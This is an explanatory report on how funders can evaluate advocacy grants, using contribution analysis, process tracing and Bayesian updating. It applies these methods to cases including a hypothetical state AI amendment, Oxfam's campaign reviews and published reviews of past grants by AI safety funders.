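A good contribution story explains how a grantee's work combined with other causes to produce a result, and states how confident the evaluator is in each part. Ton thinks funders would learn more if they asked for such stories instead of estimates of net effect. He cites a Dutch government programme that funded advocacy groups. Many of the groups filled their reports with counts of laws changed and papers published. A Dutch evaluation official said he would have preferred to learn how the groups' strategies had developed, because that would have helped him design the next round of funding.

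The revised story about Group A, for example, suggests that the group should have draft texts ready before a scandal creates an opening, and should not expect a good draft to overcome fear of the trade association. The foundation could also ask how its own money had helped. In a case Delahais describes, evaluators identified eight ways a foundation had contributed to the research it funded, such as making projects more credible to other funders.

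The story does not show how large Group A's effect was. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* advises against using the method to quantify how much a programme caused an outcome. Ton, Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that funders often want to know this, and they have explored ways to rank the importance of different causes. But most contribution analyses include no such estimate. Group A's revised story would be equally accurate whether the group had raised the amendment's chance of passing from 50 to 52 percent or from 20 to 60 percent.

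## Testing rival explanations with process tracing and Bayes' rule

The contribution story about Group A depends on links that the evaluator graded strong, moderate or weak. Another evaluator could read the same emails, choose different grades and have trouble explaining why. Process tracing makes this grading more explicit. Evaluators test causal explanations of a single case against evidence of the steps each explanation implies, and give the most weight to evidence that would be surprising if the explanation were false. Some also assign probabilities to the evidence and use Bayes' rule to calculate how much it should change their minds.

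### Listing the explanations and what each predicts

The evaluator starts from the outcome, here the committee's vote in June, and lists the explanations a well-informed person might offer. The list should include explanations nobody in the campaign has an incentive to propose, such as a deal with the trade association. The evaluator then writes down what evidence each explanation predicts, preferably before looking for it.

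| Explanation for the vote | Evidence to expect if it is true |
|---|---|
| Members lacked a workable text until Group A supplied one | Members committed themselves soon after seeing the draft, and their staff discussed its wording |
| The chair, an ally of Group C, brought colleagues along | Members heard from the chair before committing themselves, some of them as early as March |
| The newspaper story made it costly to oppose the amendment | Members who were undecided in April committed themselves in late May |
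| The trade association accepted a concession elsewhere in the bill | Its lobbyists stopped calling offices in early June, and another clause changed in its favour |

Much of the evidence an evaluator collects will fit all four explanations. Staff who praised Group A's report would probably have praised it whatever decided the vote. The dates when members committed their votes are more useful because each explanation predicts different dates. If a majority had promised their votes by the end of April, the May story can't have created that majority, although it may have stopped some members from backing out.

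Like an outcome statement, an explanation has to be specific enough to check. Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, advises evaluators to name the document, who used it and what they produced with it. An evaluator might replace "Group A influenced the state's AI policy" with "the committee took its definition of a safety report from Group A's draft of 3 April". The new claim is much easier to test but much narrower. Proof that the committee copied a definition would not explain why its members voted for the amendment.

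### The four tests

Process tracers sort evidence into four standard tests by how likely the evidence is if the claim is true and how likely if the claim is false. The claim about the definition can illustrate all four.

A **straw in the wind** is evidence that is only a little more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, the committee's lawyer may have had Group A's report on her desk, but she might well have had a copy even if the claim were false.

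A **hoop test** looks for evidence that almost certainly exists if the claim is true, so failing to find it seriously weakens the claim. Here, if the claim is true, the committee's definition should cover roughly the same situations as Group A's. Passing this test proves little, because any two competent drafters might cover the same situations.

A **smoking gun** is evidence that would be very unlikely if the claim were false, such as an odd phrase that appears in both texts and nowhere else. Finding one supports the claim more than not finding one weakens it, because the lawyer may have rewritten Group A's text in her own style.

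**Doubly decisive** evidence is almost certain to exist if the claim is true and very unlikely to exist if it is false. If the committee keeps the editing history of every amendment, that history would show which text the lawyer started from. Evaluators can't count on finding such evidence.

| Test | Likelihood if the claim is true | Likelihood if it is false | Claim's probability if evaluators find the evidence | Claim's probability if they don't |
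|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Smoking gun | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The likelihoods for the hoop and smoking-gun tests come from Befani, who uses them for a similar case in which two organisations' documents agree broadly or share identical passages. The other likelihoods are illustrative. The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule, assuming the claim had a prior probability of 0.5.

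### Bayes' rule and two worked cases

Bayes' rule, which dates from the mid-18th century, is a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) ÷ [P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C)]

Here C is the claim and E is the evidence. P(C) is the prior, the probability the evaluator gives the claim before seeing the evidence. P(E | C) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is its probability if the claim is false. The result, P(C | E), is the posterior.

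Take the claim that Group A's draft helped the senator decide to sponsor the amendment. The evaluator has no strong view beforehand and sets the prior at 0.5. A search then turns up the aide's email of 2 April, asking Group A for a draft with a narrower definition. If the draft did help, the evaluator thinks there was a 0.4 chance of finding such an email, since aides often make requests by phone. If the draft made no difference, the senator's office had little reason to ask for another version, and the evaluator puts the chance at 0.05. The posterior is:

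0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.2 ÷ 0.225 ≈ 0.89

The email is strong evidence for the claim, even though the probability that it would exist was only 0.4 if the claim was true. If the claim was false, the probability was 0.05, so the email was eight times as likely to exist if the claim was true. This ratio, 0.4 ÷ 0.05, is called the likelihood ratio. If the evaluator had searched and found no such email, the claim's probability would have fallen only to about 0.39.

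Now suppose Group A also claims that it won over a second committee member by briefing her staff. If it did, some record of the meeting almost certainly exists in a calendar or an email, so the evaluator sets that likelihood at 0.95. A record might easily exist even if the claim is false, because Group A briefed a dozen offices and didn't win them all over. The evaluator sets that likelihood at 0.5. The search finds nothing. The probability of finding no record is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 if the claim is true and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it is false, so the posterior is:

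0.5 × 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.025 ÷ 0.275 ≈ 0.09

One reason to do the arithmetic is that people tend to revise their beliefs too little when they rely on intuition. *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes* (Befani, 2021) describes an experiment in which people drew balls from a bag without knowing whether it held mostly red or mostly blue ones. Those who drew eight red balls and four blue ones put the probability that the bag was mostly red at 0.7 on average, but the correct figure was 0.97. Bayes' rule corrects this error, but an evaluator who uses poor likelihoods will still get a poor answer.

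### Why related evidence counts for less

When pieces of evidence are independent, an evaluator can multiply their likelihood ratios. Pieces are independent if, for someone who already knew whether the claim was true, finding one would not change the chance of finding another. Several weak pieces can then together provide strong support for a claim. By Befani's calculation, if each piece has a 0.6 chance of being found when the claim is true and a 0.4 chance when it is false, six independent pieces raise the claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.92, and ten raise it to more than 0.98.

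Much of the evidence about advocacy is not independent. Suppose the aide tells the evaluator in September that she asked Group A for a new draft. Without the email, her statement might also have had likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.05, a ratio of 8. Multiplying the two ratios would give 8 × 8 = 64, and a probability of about 0.98. But the email and the statement describe the same request, so the aide will probably confirm the email whether or not the draft influenced the senator. Given the email, the likelihoods of her statement might be 0.95 and 0.9. The combined ratio is then 8 × (0.95 ÷ 0.9), or about 8.4, and the claim's probability stays at about 0.89.

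The same problem arises when five members of a coalition repeat an account they agreed on at a meeting. Befani notes that staff with a weak case have more reason to coordinate what they tell an evaluator, so pieces of evidence can be independent if a claim is true but related if it is false.

An evaluator can deal with this by treating related pieces of evidence as one item with a single pair of likelihoods, or by estimating each piece's likelihood given all the pieces before it, as in the aide's case. Befani has found the second method mostly impractical in real evaluations, partly because people's estimates may not be consistent when the order of the evidence changes.

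### Patton's evaluation of a Supreme Court campaign

Michael Quinn Patton's team studied the Supreme Court campaign using the general elimination method, which needs no numbers. Several foundations had committed more than $2 million to a final nine-month push (Patton, 2008, *Advocacy Impact Evaluation*). The Atlantic Philanthropies commissioned the study to learn whether such spending made any discernible difference.

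Patton did not name the case. The advocates had worked quietly to avoid provoking opposition and feared that publicity would endanger later campaigns. The full report therefore circulated only on paper, among the people who had run or funded the campaign. The case was probably *Roper v. Simmons*, in which the Court ended the death penalty for crimes committed by juveniles. Atlantic Philanthropies' *Ending the Juvenile Death Penalty* records a $196,000 grant in 2005 to Patton's firm, Utilization-Focused Evaluation, to assess the coalition behind that effort. Conner and Williams, writing for the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, list Atlantic among the four foundations that led its funding.

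Patton's team interviewed 45 people, including the lawyers who had argued each side before the Court. The team also read the Court's opinions, more than 30 other court documents, over 20 scholarly works and the campaign's confidential files. It considered two main rival explanations. One was that the justices had decided entirely on the law and their existing views. The other was that outside influences had affected them, but something other than the final push had mattered more. Patton found that the evidence as a whole supported neither explanation, and concluded that the campaign had "contributed significantly" to the decision.

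Interviewing the opposing lawyers was a strength, since they had no reason to flatter the campaign. But the justices deliberate in private, and Patton acknowledges that until they or their clerks talk, others can only speculate about what persuaded them. It is hard to think of evidence available to his team that would have been very unlikely if the justices had decided on the law alone. Even an opinion that borrowed from the campaign's briefs would not qualify, because a justice who had already decided could borrow from them too. Outsiders can't see how the team dealt with this problem, because the report is confidential. The client had also helped to pay for the campaign. The verdict deserves some weight as an experienced evaluator's judgment, but a funder should not treat it as a demonstrated result.

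Patton's rule was to stop searching for evidence once different sources agreed and new ones added nothing. The rule can mislead evaluators when most of the sources belong to one coalition, whose members may agree because they have been talking to each other.

Funders also wanted to know whether a cheaper campaign would have worked. Patton answered that removing any part of the campaign might have endangered the result, but that only an experiment in parallel universes could prove it either way.

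### Oxfam's randomly chosen campaigns

Patton studied a victory that a funder had picked, but Oxfam Great Britain, the aid organisation, did not let its staff choose which projects to evaluate. Each year since 2011 it has evaluated a random sample of projects that had finished or were well under way, according to Oxfam's *How are effectiveness reviews carried out?*. For policy campaigns it drew about eight a year and had an external evaluator assess them using process tracing, according to Coffman's *Week 9*. Random selection brings failures and dull cases into the sample too, so an organisation can find out how often its campaigns make a difference.

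Oxfam's *Process Tracing*, a draft protocol, has eight steps. The evaluator reconstructs the theory of change with the campaign's staff, chooses up to three important outcomes with them, documents what the campaign did, and checks how far the outcomes happened. The evaluator then looks widely for plausible explanations of each outcome and writes a "causal story" for each explanation, with the evidence that would strengthen or weaken it. The last three steps are to test the stories, write a report and give the campaign a contribution score for each outcome. Oxfam hoped evaluators would find a "signature" (a "smoking gun" in the four tests), meaning evidence that points unmistakably to one cause, such as an official policy that repeats a campaign's own text.

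The five-level score combines how fully an outcome happened with how much the campaign contributed to it. Group A's amendment passed in full, so if the evaluator judged its contribution "important", the group would get the second-highest score, the same as a group that made a "crucial" contribution to a partial victory. The scoring key has no entry for a full victory to which a campaign made only "some" contribution, although this must be common when several groups want the same law. The score also doesn't show how confident the evaluator was. A foundation comparing grants by such scores would need to read the reports behind them.

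One of the reviews covered a campaign for universal health care in Ghana, and evaluators have since used that review to develop the method. CDI's *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns* discusses the review alongside a study of whether an index of governments' commitment to fighting hunger had changed policy in Tanzania.

Near the end of the second year, Hutchings and Bowman described in *APC Week* what they and their Oxfam colleagues had learned. Campaigns rarely had an explicit theory of change, and extracting one from staff took time. Interim outcomes were hard to choose, because an outcome too close to the campaign's own activities is trivial and one too far from them can't be linked to them. Hutchings and Bowman were also unsure what should count as credible evidence when there was no signature, and whether they could answer the charge that qualitative research is biased towards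 good news.

The protocol also gives campaigning priority over evaluation. If questioning an official might harm a campaign, the evaluator may have to leave that person out, then explain the omission and how it weakened the findings. The rule is reasonable for a campaigning organisation, but the officials left out are often the people who know why a policy changed.

Oxfam has continued to adapt the method. In a 2022 evaluation of its influencing work in the Horn, East and Central Africa, it combined process tracing with outcome harvesting to examine two outcomes.

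### Contribution tracing and a trial in Uganda

*Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017), which introduced "contribution tracing", also uses the Ghana campaign as its worked example. The evaluator writes a precise claim about what the advocate contributed and lists the evidence that could support or undermine it. The evaluator then estimates how likely each piece of evidence is to be found if the claim is true and if it is false, collects the evidence, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much confidence the claim deserves.

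Befani divides the evidence into what a supporter of the claim would "love to see" (a smoking gun) and what they would "hate not to see" (a hoop test). Evaluators who hope a campaign worked tend to look for smoking guns, so she urges them to look equally hard for evidence whose absence would discredit the claim.

*Influencing policy change in Uganda*, from the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a research organisation, describes a trial of the method. In October 2014 the board of the Uganda Wildlife Authority agreed to double the share of each gorilla-tourism permit fee that goes to local communities, from $5 to $10. A network called the Uganda Poverty and Conservation Learning Group appeared to have hastened and shaped the decision. An in-house IIED team, advised on method by Befani, tested this. The team started with two simple rival hypotheses, that the network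 had influenced the decision and that it had not, and refined or rejected them as evidence came in.

In IIED's *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* (2017), Befani reports several causes. The network's research had linked illegal activity in the park to local anger about how the authority shared its revenue, which worried the authority. Communities were also pressing for a larger share, particularly because the permit price had just gone up. One member of the network also belonged to the authority.

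The team was not very confident in some parts of the claim because it could not talk to people who might have had stronger evidence. This made it less confident in the whole claim. For example, if a claim requires three independent steps to be true, and each has a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole claim is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

The team deserves credit for reporting limited confidence, since a purely narrative report could easily have hidden the gaps. But the team was not independent of the network, and IIED published its report as an output of the wider Poverty and Conservation Learning Group. A single trial also can't show that using probabilities improved anyone's judgment. Testing that would require giving the same evidence to evaluators who used probabilities and evaluators who didn't, in a case where the truth later became known.

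Few evaluators have tried contribution tracing. In a 2021 guide that draws on six applications, Befani warns commissioners that people with experience of the method are hard to find. Naeve and colleagues nevertheless suggest that process tracing with Bayesian updating, combined with other methods, may help evaluators judge how effective advocacy is overall.

### Invented likelihoods

Critics can fairly object that an evaluator has made up the numbers. Nobody has counted how often aides email advocates whose drafts turn out not to matter, so the 0.05 in Group A's case is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

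The guess is also easy to get wrong, because "the claim is false" can cover several situations. Perhaps Group C had already persuaded the senator to sponsor something, and her aide was just looking for a usable text. The email would then be about as likely as if the claim were true, say 0.4. If the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance of this situation when the claim is false, the email's likelihood under "false" rises from 0.05 to 0.225, the average of 0.4 and 0.05, and the posterior drops from 0.89 to 0.64. An evaluator who never thought of Group C would not know that 0.89 was too high.

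Defenders reply that evaluators make these guesses anyway when they call evidence "strong", and that a stated number is easier to challenge. *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis* makes this argument for case studies in general. The trade association's lawyer could say that 0.05 is too low, and the evaluator could ask a few legislative aides how often they request new drafts from groups whose text they don't need. The original guess may still be inaccurate, but people who disagree with it have something specific to investigate.

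Evaluators can also use ranges instead of single likelihoods. Befani converts verbal judgments into intervals, so that "highly confident" that the evidence would not appear means a likelihood between 0.05 and 0.15. If the email's likelihood was between 0.3 and 0.5 if the claim is true, and between 0.05 and 0.15 if it is false, the posterior lies between 0.67 and 0.91. This range shows uncertainty that the single figure of 0.89 hides. Evaluators should also use a range for the prior, because a sceptic who started at 0.2 would end at 0.67 even with the original likelihoods.

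In some formal procedures for collecting such estimates, several experts work separately and an analyst combines their answers, while in others the experts discuss the question until they agree. A foundation is unlikely to pay for this on a $200,000 grant. It could more cheaply ask the evaluator to write down the likelihoods before searching for evidence, and ask a colleague who doesn't know what the search found to do the same.

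Befani suggests being suspicious when an evaluator assigns a low probability to finding a piece of evidence both if the claim is true and if it is false. A low probability if the claim is false makes the evidence look strong when it is found, and a low probability if the claim is true makes its absence look harmless. An evaluator who wants the claim to be true therefore has a motive to set both low.

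### Missing documents and interested witnesses

Finding no meeting record lowered the probability of Group A's second claim to 0.09 only because the evaluator expected nearly every meeting to leave one. Some legislative offices keep poor calendars or delete old emails. If only about 60 percent of meetings leave a record, the likelihoods of finding one might be 0.6 and 0.3 instead of 0.95 and 0.5, and finding none would lower the probability only to about 0.36. Before drawing conclusions from a gap in an office's records, an evaluator should therefore find out how the office keeps them, whether anyone searched them properly, and whether the office refused to release any.

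An evaluator using Bayes' rule can account for a witness's interest in the result when setting the likelihoods. Group A's director will say that the draft mattered whether or not it did, so the likelihood of her statement might be 0.95 if the draft mattered and 0.9 if it didn't. Her statement then raises the probability of the claim only from 0.5 to 0.51. Praise from Group C's lobbyist, a rival for the credit, is much stronger evidence. If its likelihoods are 0.3 and 0.03, it raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.91. But an interest can be hard to recognise. An evaluator may treat a friendly official's praise as a smoking gun without knowing that the official hopes to work with the group again.

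Coffman describes how researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, measured some of this courtesy. They asked policymakers and political insiders to rate how much various advocacy groups had influenced a school choice law in Louisiana, and included a group that did not exist. The invented group's ratings gave them a zero point for the real groups. If legislators rated a real group no higher than the invented one, their praise would be weak evidence that the group had influenced the law.

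### When several explanations are partly true

Several explanations for why a law passed can be true together, as in the revised contribution story, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against the others. This differs from a murder inquiry, where proof that one suspect did it usually clears the rest.

Befani handles this by comparing each claim only with its own opposite. An evaluator might give the claim about Group A's draft a probability of 0.89 and a claim about the newspaper story 0.8. The figures don't have to add up to 1, because both claims can be true. They also don't show how to divide the credit, so an evaluator would have to do that some other way.

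Fairfield and Charman take a stricter approach, comparing mutually exclusive explanations, which directs the evaluator to the most useful evidence. For the committee vote, the explanations could be that the story alone was enough, that the draft alone was enough, that the vote needed both, or that it needed neither. If members had begun writing their own text in the days after the story, that would suggest they would have acted without Group A. If they had asked when they could vote on the existing draft, the evidence would be more ambiguous, since people seldom write a text when they already have one.

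A high probability, like a contribution story, does not show the size of the effect. In *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, Befani and Mayne say they aim to increase confidence that an intervention had an impact, not to measure that impact. IIED's short guide, *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, also cautions that the method cannot estimate an intervention's net effect. A foundation would be wrong to read 0.89 as the share of the amendment it paid for, or as the amount by which Group A raised the amendment's chances.

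## How AI safety funders have reviewed their past grants

AI safety funders have published much simpler reviews than the IIED team's study of the decision on gorilla permits, although an evaluator could trace the effects of an AI policy grant just as carefully. These reviews include an outsider's survey of one fund's early grants and the largest funder's annual letters, updates and forecast scores. The European AI & Society Fund, which supports work on rights and social justice, has compiled its grantees' own reports. None of these publications was designed to use contribution analysis, process tracing, outcome harvesting or bellwether interviews, though some of the reasoning in them is similar.

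Funders also review grants without publishing the results. Before renewing a grant, staff may question the grantee at length and write an internal memo. The lack of a public review is therefore weak evidence about how carefully a funder examines its grants.

### An outsider's review of 23 small grants

The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, supports people and organisations working on AI safety and other long-run risks. Its first two rounds went mostly to established organisations, with little explanation. A later team made more speculative grants and explained them at greater length, which gave outsiders reasoning to check. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) reviewed the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, whose grantees had all had at least two years to produce something. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of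 interest, which left 23 grants worth $803,650.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven grants did as well as expected or better, and six did worse or failed. There was too little information to judge the remaining six, which received 36 percent of the money. The fund's success rate was therefore between 48 percent, if all six failed, and 74 percent, if all six succeeded. Sempere spoke of a success rate of 30 to 40 percent, which is close to the successful grants' share of the money (41 percent) but lower than their share of all grants. He found the figure disappointing at first, then suggested it might be about right for a fund that deliberately takes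 large risks.

He relied mainly on brief searches of Google and two online forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and contacted few people. He aimed to get 80 percent of the value in 20 percent of the time. At first he took a lack of search results as a sign of failure. But when he followed up on some of those grants, several grantees seemed to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

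This would be a bigger problem with policy grants. A search for Group A would find its report, but not the draft it sent to the senator's office on 3 April or the aide's email requesting that draft. A group that worked only through private briefings could end up in the last row of the table no matter how much it had achieved. In process-tracing terms, a public record works as a hoop test only if successful grantees almost always leave one.

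Sempere published two of his assessments in full, and neither concerned policy. The first was of a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Before the grant, his videos averaged about 20,000 views. The nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000, and Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view. He added that Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters, so the raw figures would overstate the fund's Shapley value (its average added value over every order in which the contributors could have joined), but he did not calculate that value. Sempere also thought that views mattered less than whether they led to new researchers, donors or some wider change, which he couldn't measure.

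The other published assessment was of a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow. The centre's organiser told Sempere that the grant had kept the centre open until 2020, after which it became financially independent. That implies the centre would have closed sooner without the grant, which is a claim about the first link, from the grant to the work. The organiser knew the centre's finances but also had a reason to be grateful.

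The verdicts also depend on what "expected" meant. Sempere could read the fund's reasons for each grant, but he found some opaque and suspected that the grantmakers had sometimes chosen not to publish things they knew. He was therefore comparing results with expectations he had partly reconstructed. Dated predictions, like those in Group A's January record, would have given him a firmer standard.

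His most useful finding for a grantmaker was that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better than people who hadn't. He could classify only 17 grants, so the evidence is only suggestive. The public version doesn't list all the grants, so readers can't check the pattern or use the review to judge how well the fund chose policy projects.

### Coefficient Giving's account of its record

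The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as the field's biggest funder by far. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026), Alexander Berger lists what he considers the organisation's biggest successes, and he is much more specific about housing law than about AI law.

Berger writes that grantees "led the charge" on two housing reforms that will allow hundreds of thousands of new homes: City of Yes, a change to New York City's zoning rules, and SB 79, a California law. Readers can look up both reforms. A year earlier, Open Philanthropy wrote in its review of 2024 that its grantee Open New York "played an important role" in the New York reform. "Led the charge" is a stronger claim because it implies that the grantees did more than other groups. Neither publication explains the change in wording or describes what the mayor,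 the city council or other groups did, so readers don't have the evidence to judge the stronger claim.

The funder has a better case that its early housing grants changed how much work was done. According to Berger, many academics in the early and mid-2010s thought that zoning made housing expensive, but hardly anyone was organising around it. A few small grants were enough to make his organisation the movement's largest funder. When a field has so few donors, another is unlikely to provide the same money. The argument is weaker for more recent grants, since a movement that has won major reforms will raise money elsewhere more easily.

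In discussing AI, Berger claims that from 2015 the organisation "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" and supported people who later did influential work in alignment, control and governance, but he does not name any laws. His main example is MATS, a research training programme. In 2019 it was a student side project, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger discloses that his wife joined its staff in December.

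The careers of MATS alumni are an interim outcome, a step towards safer AI or better laws. By themselves, they are weak evidence of the programme's effect, because MATS admits only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and many people that capable and interested would probably have found similar jobs anyway. MATS has many applicants, so an evaluator could test this by comparing the careers of those it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. A comparison like this is rarely possible for a law.

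The difference between the two entries does not show that AI grantees had less influence on laws. California adopted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025, the same year as SB 79. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines how the state is putting SB 53 into practice, which is a separate question from who got it passed. Berger's list of successes includes SB 79 but not SB 53. Perhaps grantees did little for the AI law, or did a lot but preferred not to publicize it. The funder may also have wanted to see whether the law worked before calling it a success. The omission is about equally likely under each of these explanations, so it is weak evidence of grantees' influence at best.

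Coefficient Giving has been more open about its disappointments in AI policy than about its influence. In its review of 2024, published under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it called that year's progress on AI policy disappointing. California's governor had vetoed a bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required risk assessments, and well-publicised forums in the US Senate had not led to significant legislation. Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped and helped to cause a backlash. He thought the original version of the California bill seemed to have mobilised some influential opponents, but found it hard to say how much opposition was inevitable as the money at stake grew.

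This comes close to the negative outcomes that Wilson-Grau and Britt tell harvesters to ask for, which few funders volunteer. But Berger attributes the possible mistakes to the AI safety community in general, so a reader can't tell whether any grant contributed. An evaluator could investigate the suspicion by collecting dated statements from the bill's opponents. If the first version of the bill provoked them, many should have spoken out before legislators amended it and objected to provisions that the amendments later removed. If the growing stakes provoked them, their objections should have continued in much the same form after the amendments.

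Coefficient Giving's later update, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), mostly describes how much the funder is giving and how fast. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to exceed $1 billion in 2026. The update presents these sums as a proxy for the number of good opportunities its staff were finding. They reflect the funder's effort and confidence, but don't show whether earlier grants worked. Some renewals do suggest that the funder was satisfied with earlier grants. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, received $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four. The funder presumably judged Epoch's earlier work a success, but the update contains little of the evidence behind that judgement.

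The AI programme as a whole also has no single plan to be tested against. Berger writes that the organisation has no single theory of change for making AI go well and backs a range of approaches instead. That is a sensible response to uncertainty. Each grant can still have its own theory of change, and the organisation asks applicants for one.

### Giving credit to others

Coefficient Giving has twice publicly limited the credit it claims. For example, it counts its support for late-stage trials of the R21 malaria vaccine among its successes, but in a footnote Berger says Katharine Collins deserves much more of the credit than the funding does. Collins co-invented the vaccine as a graduate student and now works for the funder as a programme officer.

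Open Philanthropy generally left grants it had advised for outside donors out of its public database, partly to avoid taking "undue credit" for their work. The database mostly recorded money from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's funds. This avoided counting the same grant twice but hid a growing part of the organisation's influence. In 2025, donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $200 million of the money it directed.

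Neither practice used a formula. Berger judged that the inventor had done more than a later funder, which hardly anyone would dispute, and the database rule depended on whose money it was. Credit for advocacy is harder to divide because the contributors often do similar work at the same time. Berger credits grantees generously on housing and AI, but he does not weigh their contributions against those of other funders, allied groups or outside events.

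### A detailed account of other foundations' success

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from late 2020, opens with the organisation's most detailed public account of how a grant changed policy, though the grant came from other foundations. As the Soviet Union was breaking up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on its nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and other researchers wrote a report, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then stayed behind with Senate aides to draft what became the Nunn-Lugar Act, which helped former Soviet states dismantle thousands of warheads. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect".

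This account resembles process tracing. It follows the report from the foundations' money to the text of the bill, and a senator who could have kept the credit confirms a central step. But a footnote contains evidence for a rival explanation. Carter and William Perry recall that the two senators and their staff were already "working on a similar scheme for joint action". The report may have hastened the law, improved it or won over other senators, as Nunn's remarks suggest. It may also have made little difference to whether a similar law passed. A process tracer would look for the aides' earlier drafts and compare them with the Act.

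Open Philanthropy did not pursue the question and did not need to, since it used the case only to illustrate how much good technology governance can do. The same post lists 37 of the funder's grants that were at least partly about AI governance, with rough guesses at how much of each supported that work. It explains the funder's priorities and gives examples of useful work in the field, whether or not Open Philanthropy funded it, but it does not evaluate what each of the 37 grants achieved.

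### What the European AI & Society Fund learned from its grantees

The European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023) is more systematic. Sixteen organisations that had won grants in the fund's first open call reported on their work in April 2023. They included digital rights groups such as Access Now and European Digital Rights (EDRi), and groups representing patients, migrants and sex workers. The fund then grouped their accounts by the objectives and indicators in its own strategy. One indicator was whether groups had the skills to do policy work, and another was whether policymakers recognised their expertise and adopted their recommendations.

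Setting indicators in advance makes it harder to redefine success afterwards. But these indicators have no numbers, dates or probabilities, so almost any progress would satisfy them. For example, the fund could report that all 16 organisations said they were recognised as experts in their fields, without having decided what level of recognition would count as failure.

Grantees' reports are good evidence of what they did. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties knows whether it hired a technology fellow, and the European Patients' Forum knows that it trained 20 people. An evaluator can easily check such claims against payrolls and attendance lists, and few grantees would risk inventing them.

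The reports also help show whether the grant changed the work, especially for newcomers. Health Action International wrote that it learned from meetings with other grantees how important the EU's AI Act was, and built an advocacy programme around the Act as a result. The European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance had no earlier experience with digital policy. Both would plausibly have done little on AI without the grant. This is less clear for Access Now and EDRi, which already worked on technology and might have taken up the Act with other money. The fund concluded that in most cases the work would not have happened without the added capacity. Grantees are well placed to know this, but they were worried about future funding, which gave them a reason to stress how much they needed it.

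Self-reports are much weaker evidence about changes in policy. In 2023, the European Parliament adopted a position on the AI Act that included many of the grantees' demands, such as bans on predictive policing and on real-time biometric identification in public places. EDRi told the fund that "without this coalition there wouldn't be any of the achievements". But EDRi helped coordinate the coalition, and the fund did not investigate what members of the Parliament would have done without it. The coalition passed a hoop test because the text matched many of its demands, but anyone else who had asked for the same bans would have passed it too.

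The Parliament's position was also an interim outcome, because the Act was still under negotiation when the European AI & Society Fund published its *Impact report* in October 2023. Grantees described the Council, which represents the member states' governments, as opaque and closed to groups like theirs. Political conditions have since become less favourable. The report's web page now points readers to a briefing on how civil society groups are responding to an EU "deregulation push".

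Two claims in the European AI & Society Fund's report are stronger than the rest. Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the Act through the Parliament, acknowledged at public events that campaigns by Access Now and EDRi had helped bring facial recognition into the negotiations. He was sympathetic, but he knew the negotiations first-hand and was not a grantee. The other claim concerns the European Commission's request for technical standards, in which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties pointed out errors that the Commission then addressed. The fund says that no other organisation had identified the errors or campaigned on them. If that is right, the counterfactual is unusually clear, and an evaluator could test the claim by comparing the two versions of the request with the group's letters.

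Claims to have blocked a proposal are harder to check this way. The sex workers' alliance reported that it had blocked proposals to force sex workers to disclose sensitive information under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. Because the claimed success was keeping a clause out, an evaluator can't look for the alliance's wording in the final law. The evaluator would need to find out who else opposed the clause and whether it ever had enough votes to pass.

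The report does include disappointments, which makes it somewhat more believable. Grantees did not win an outright ban on using certain AI tools against migrants, and Friends of the Earth Europe found it hard to work with organisations whose interests were so different from its own. Yet the fund also used the results to argue that more money would achieve more. The fund could have turned the synthesis into a harvest in Wilson-Grau and Britt's sense by sending a random sample of the claims to parliamentary staff and rival lobbyists.

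### Why funders keep reviews informal or private

Advocates who influence a law often need to keep their role private. Patton's Supreme Court evaluation circulated only on paper for this reason. Secrecy probably matters more in AI policy than it once did. Open Philanthropy described a well-organised lobby against safety regulation emerging in 2024, and such a lobby would benefit from knowing which meetings had worked. But this is mainly a reason to delay publication. Two or three years after a vote, when staff have left and the bill is law, a funder could publish much more with little risk.

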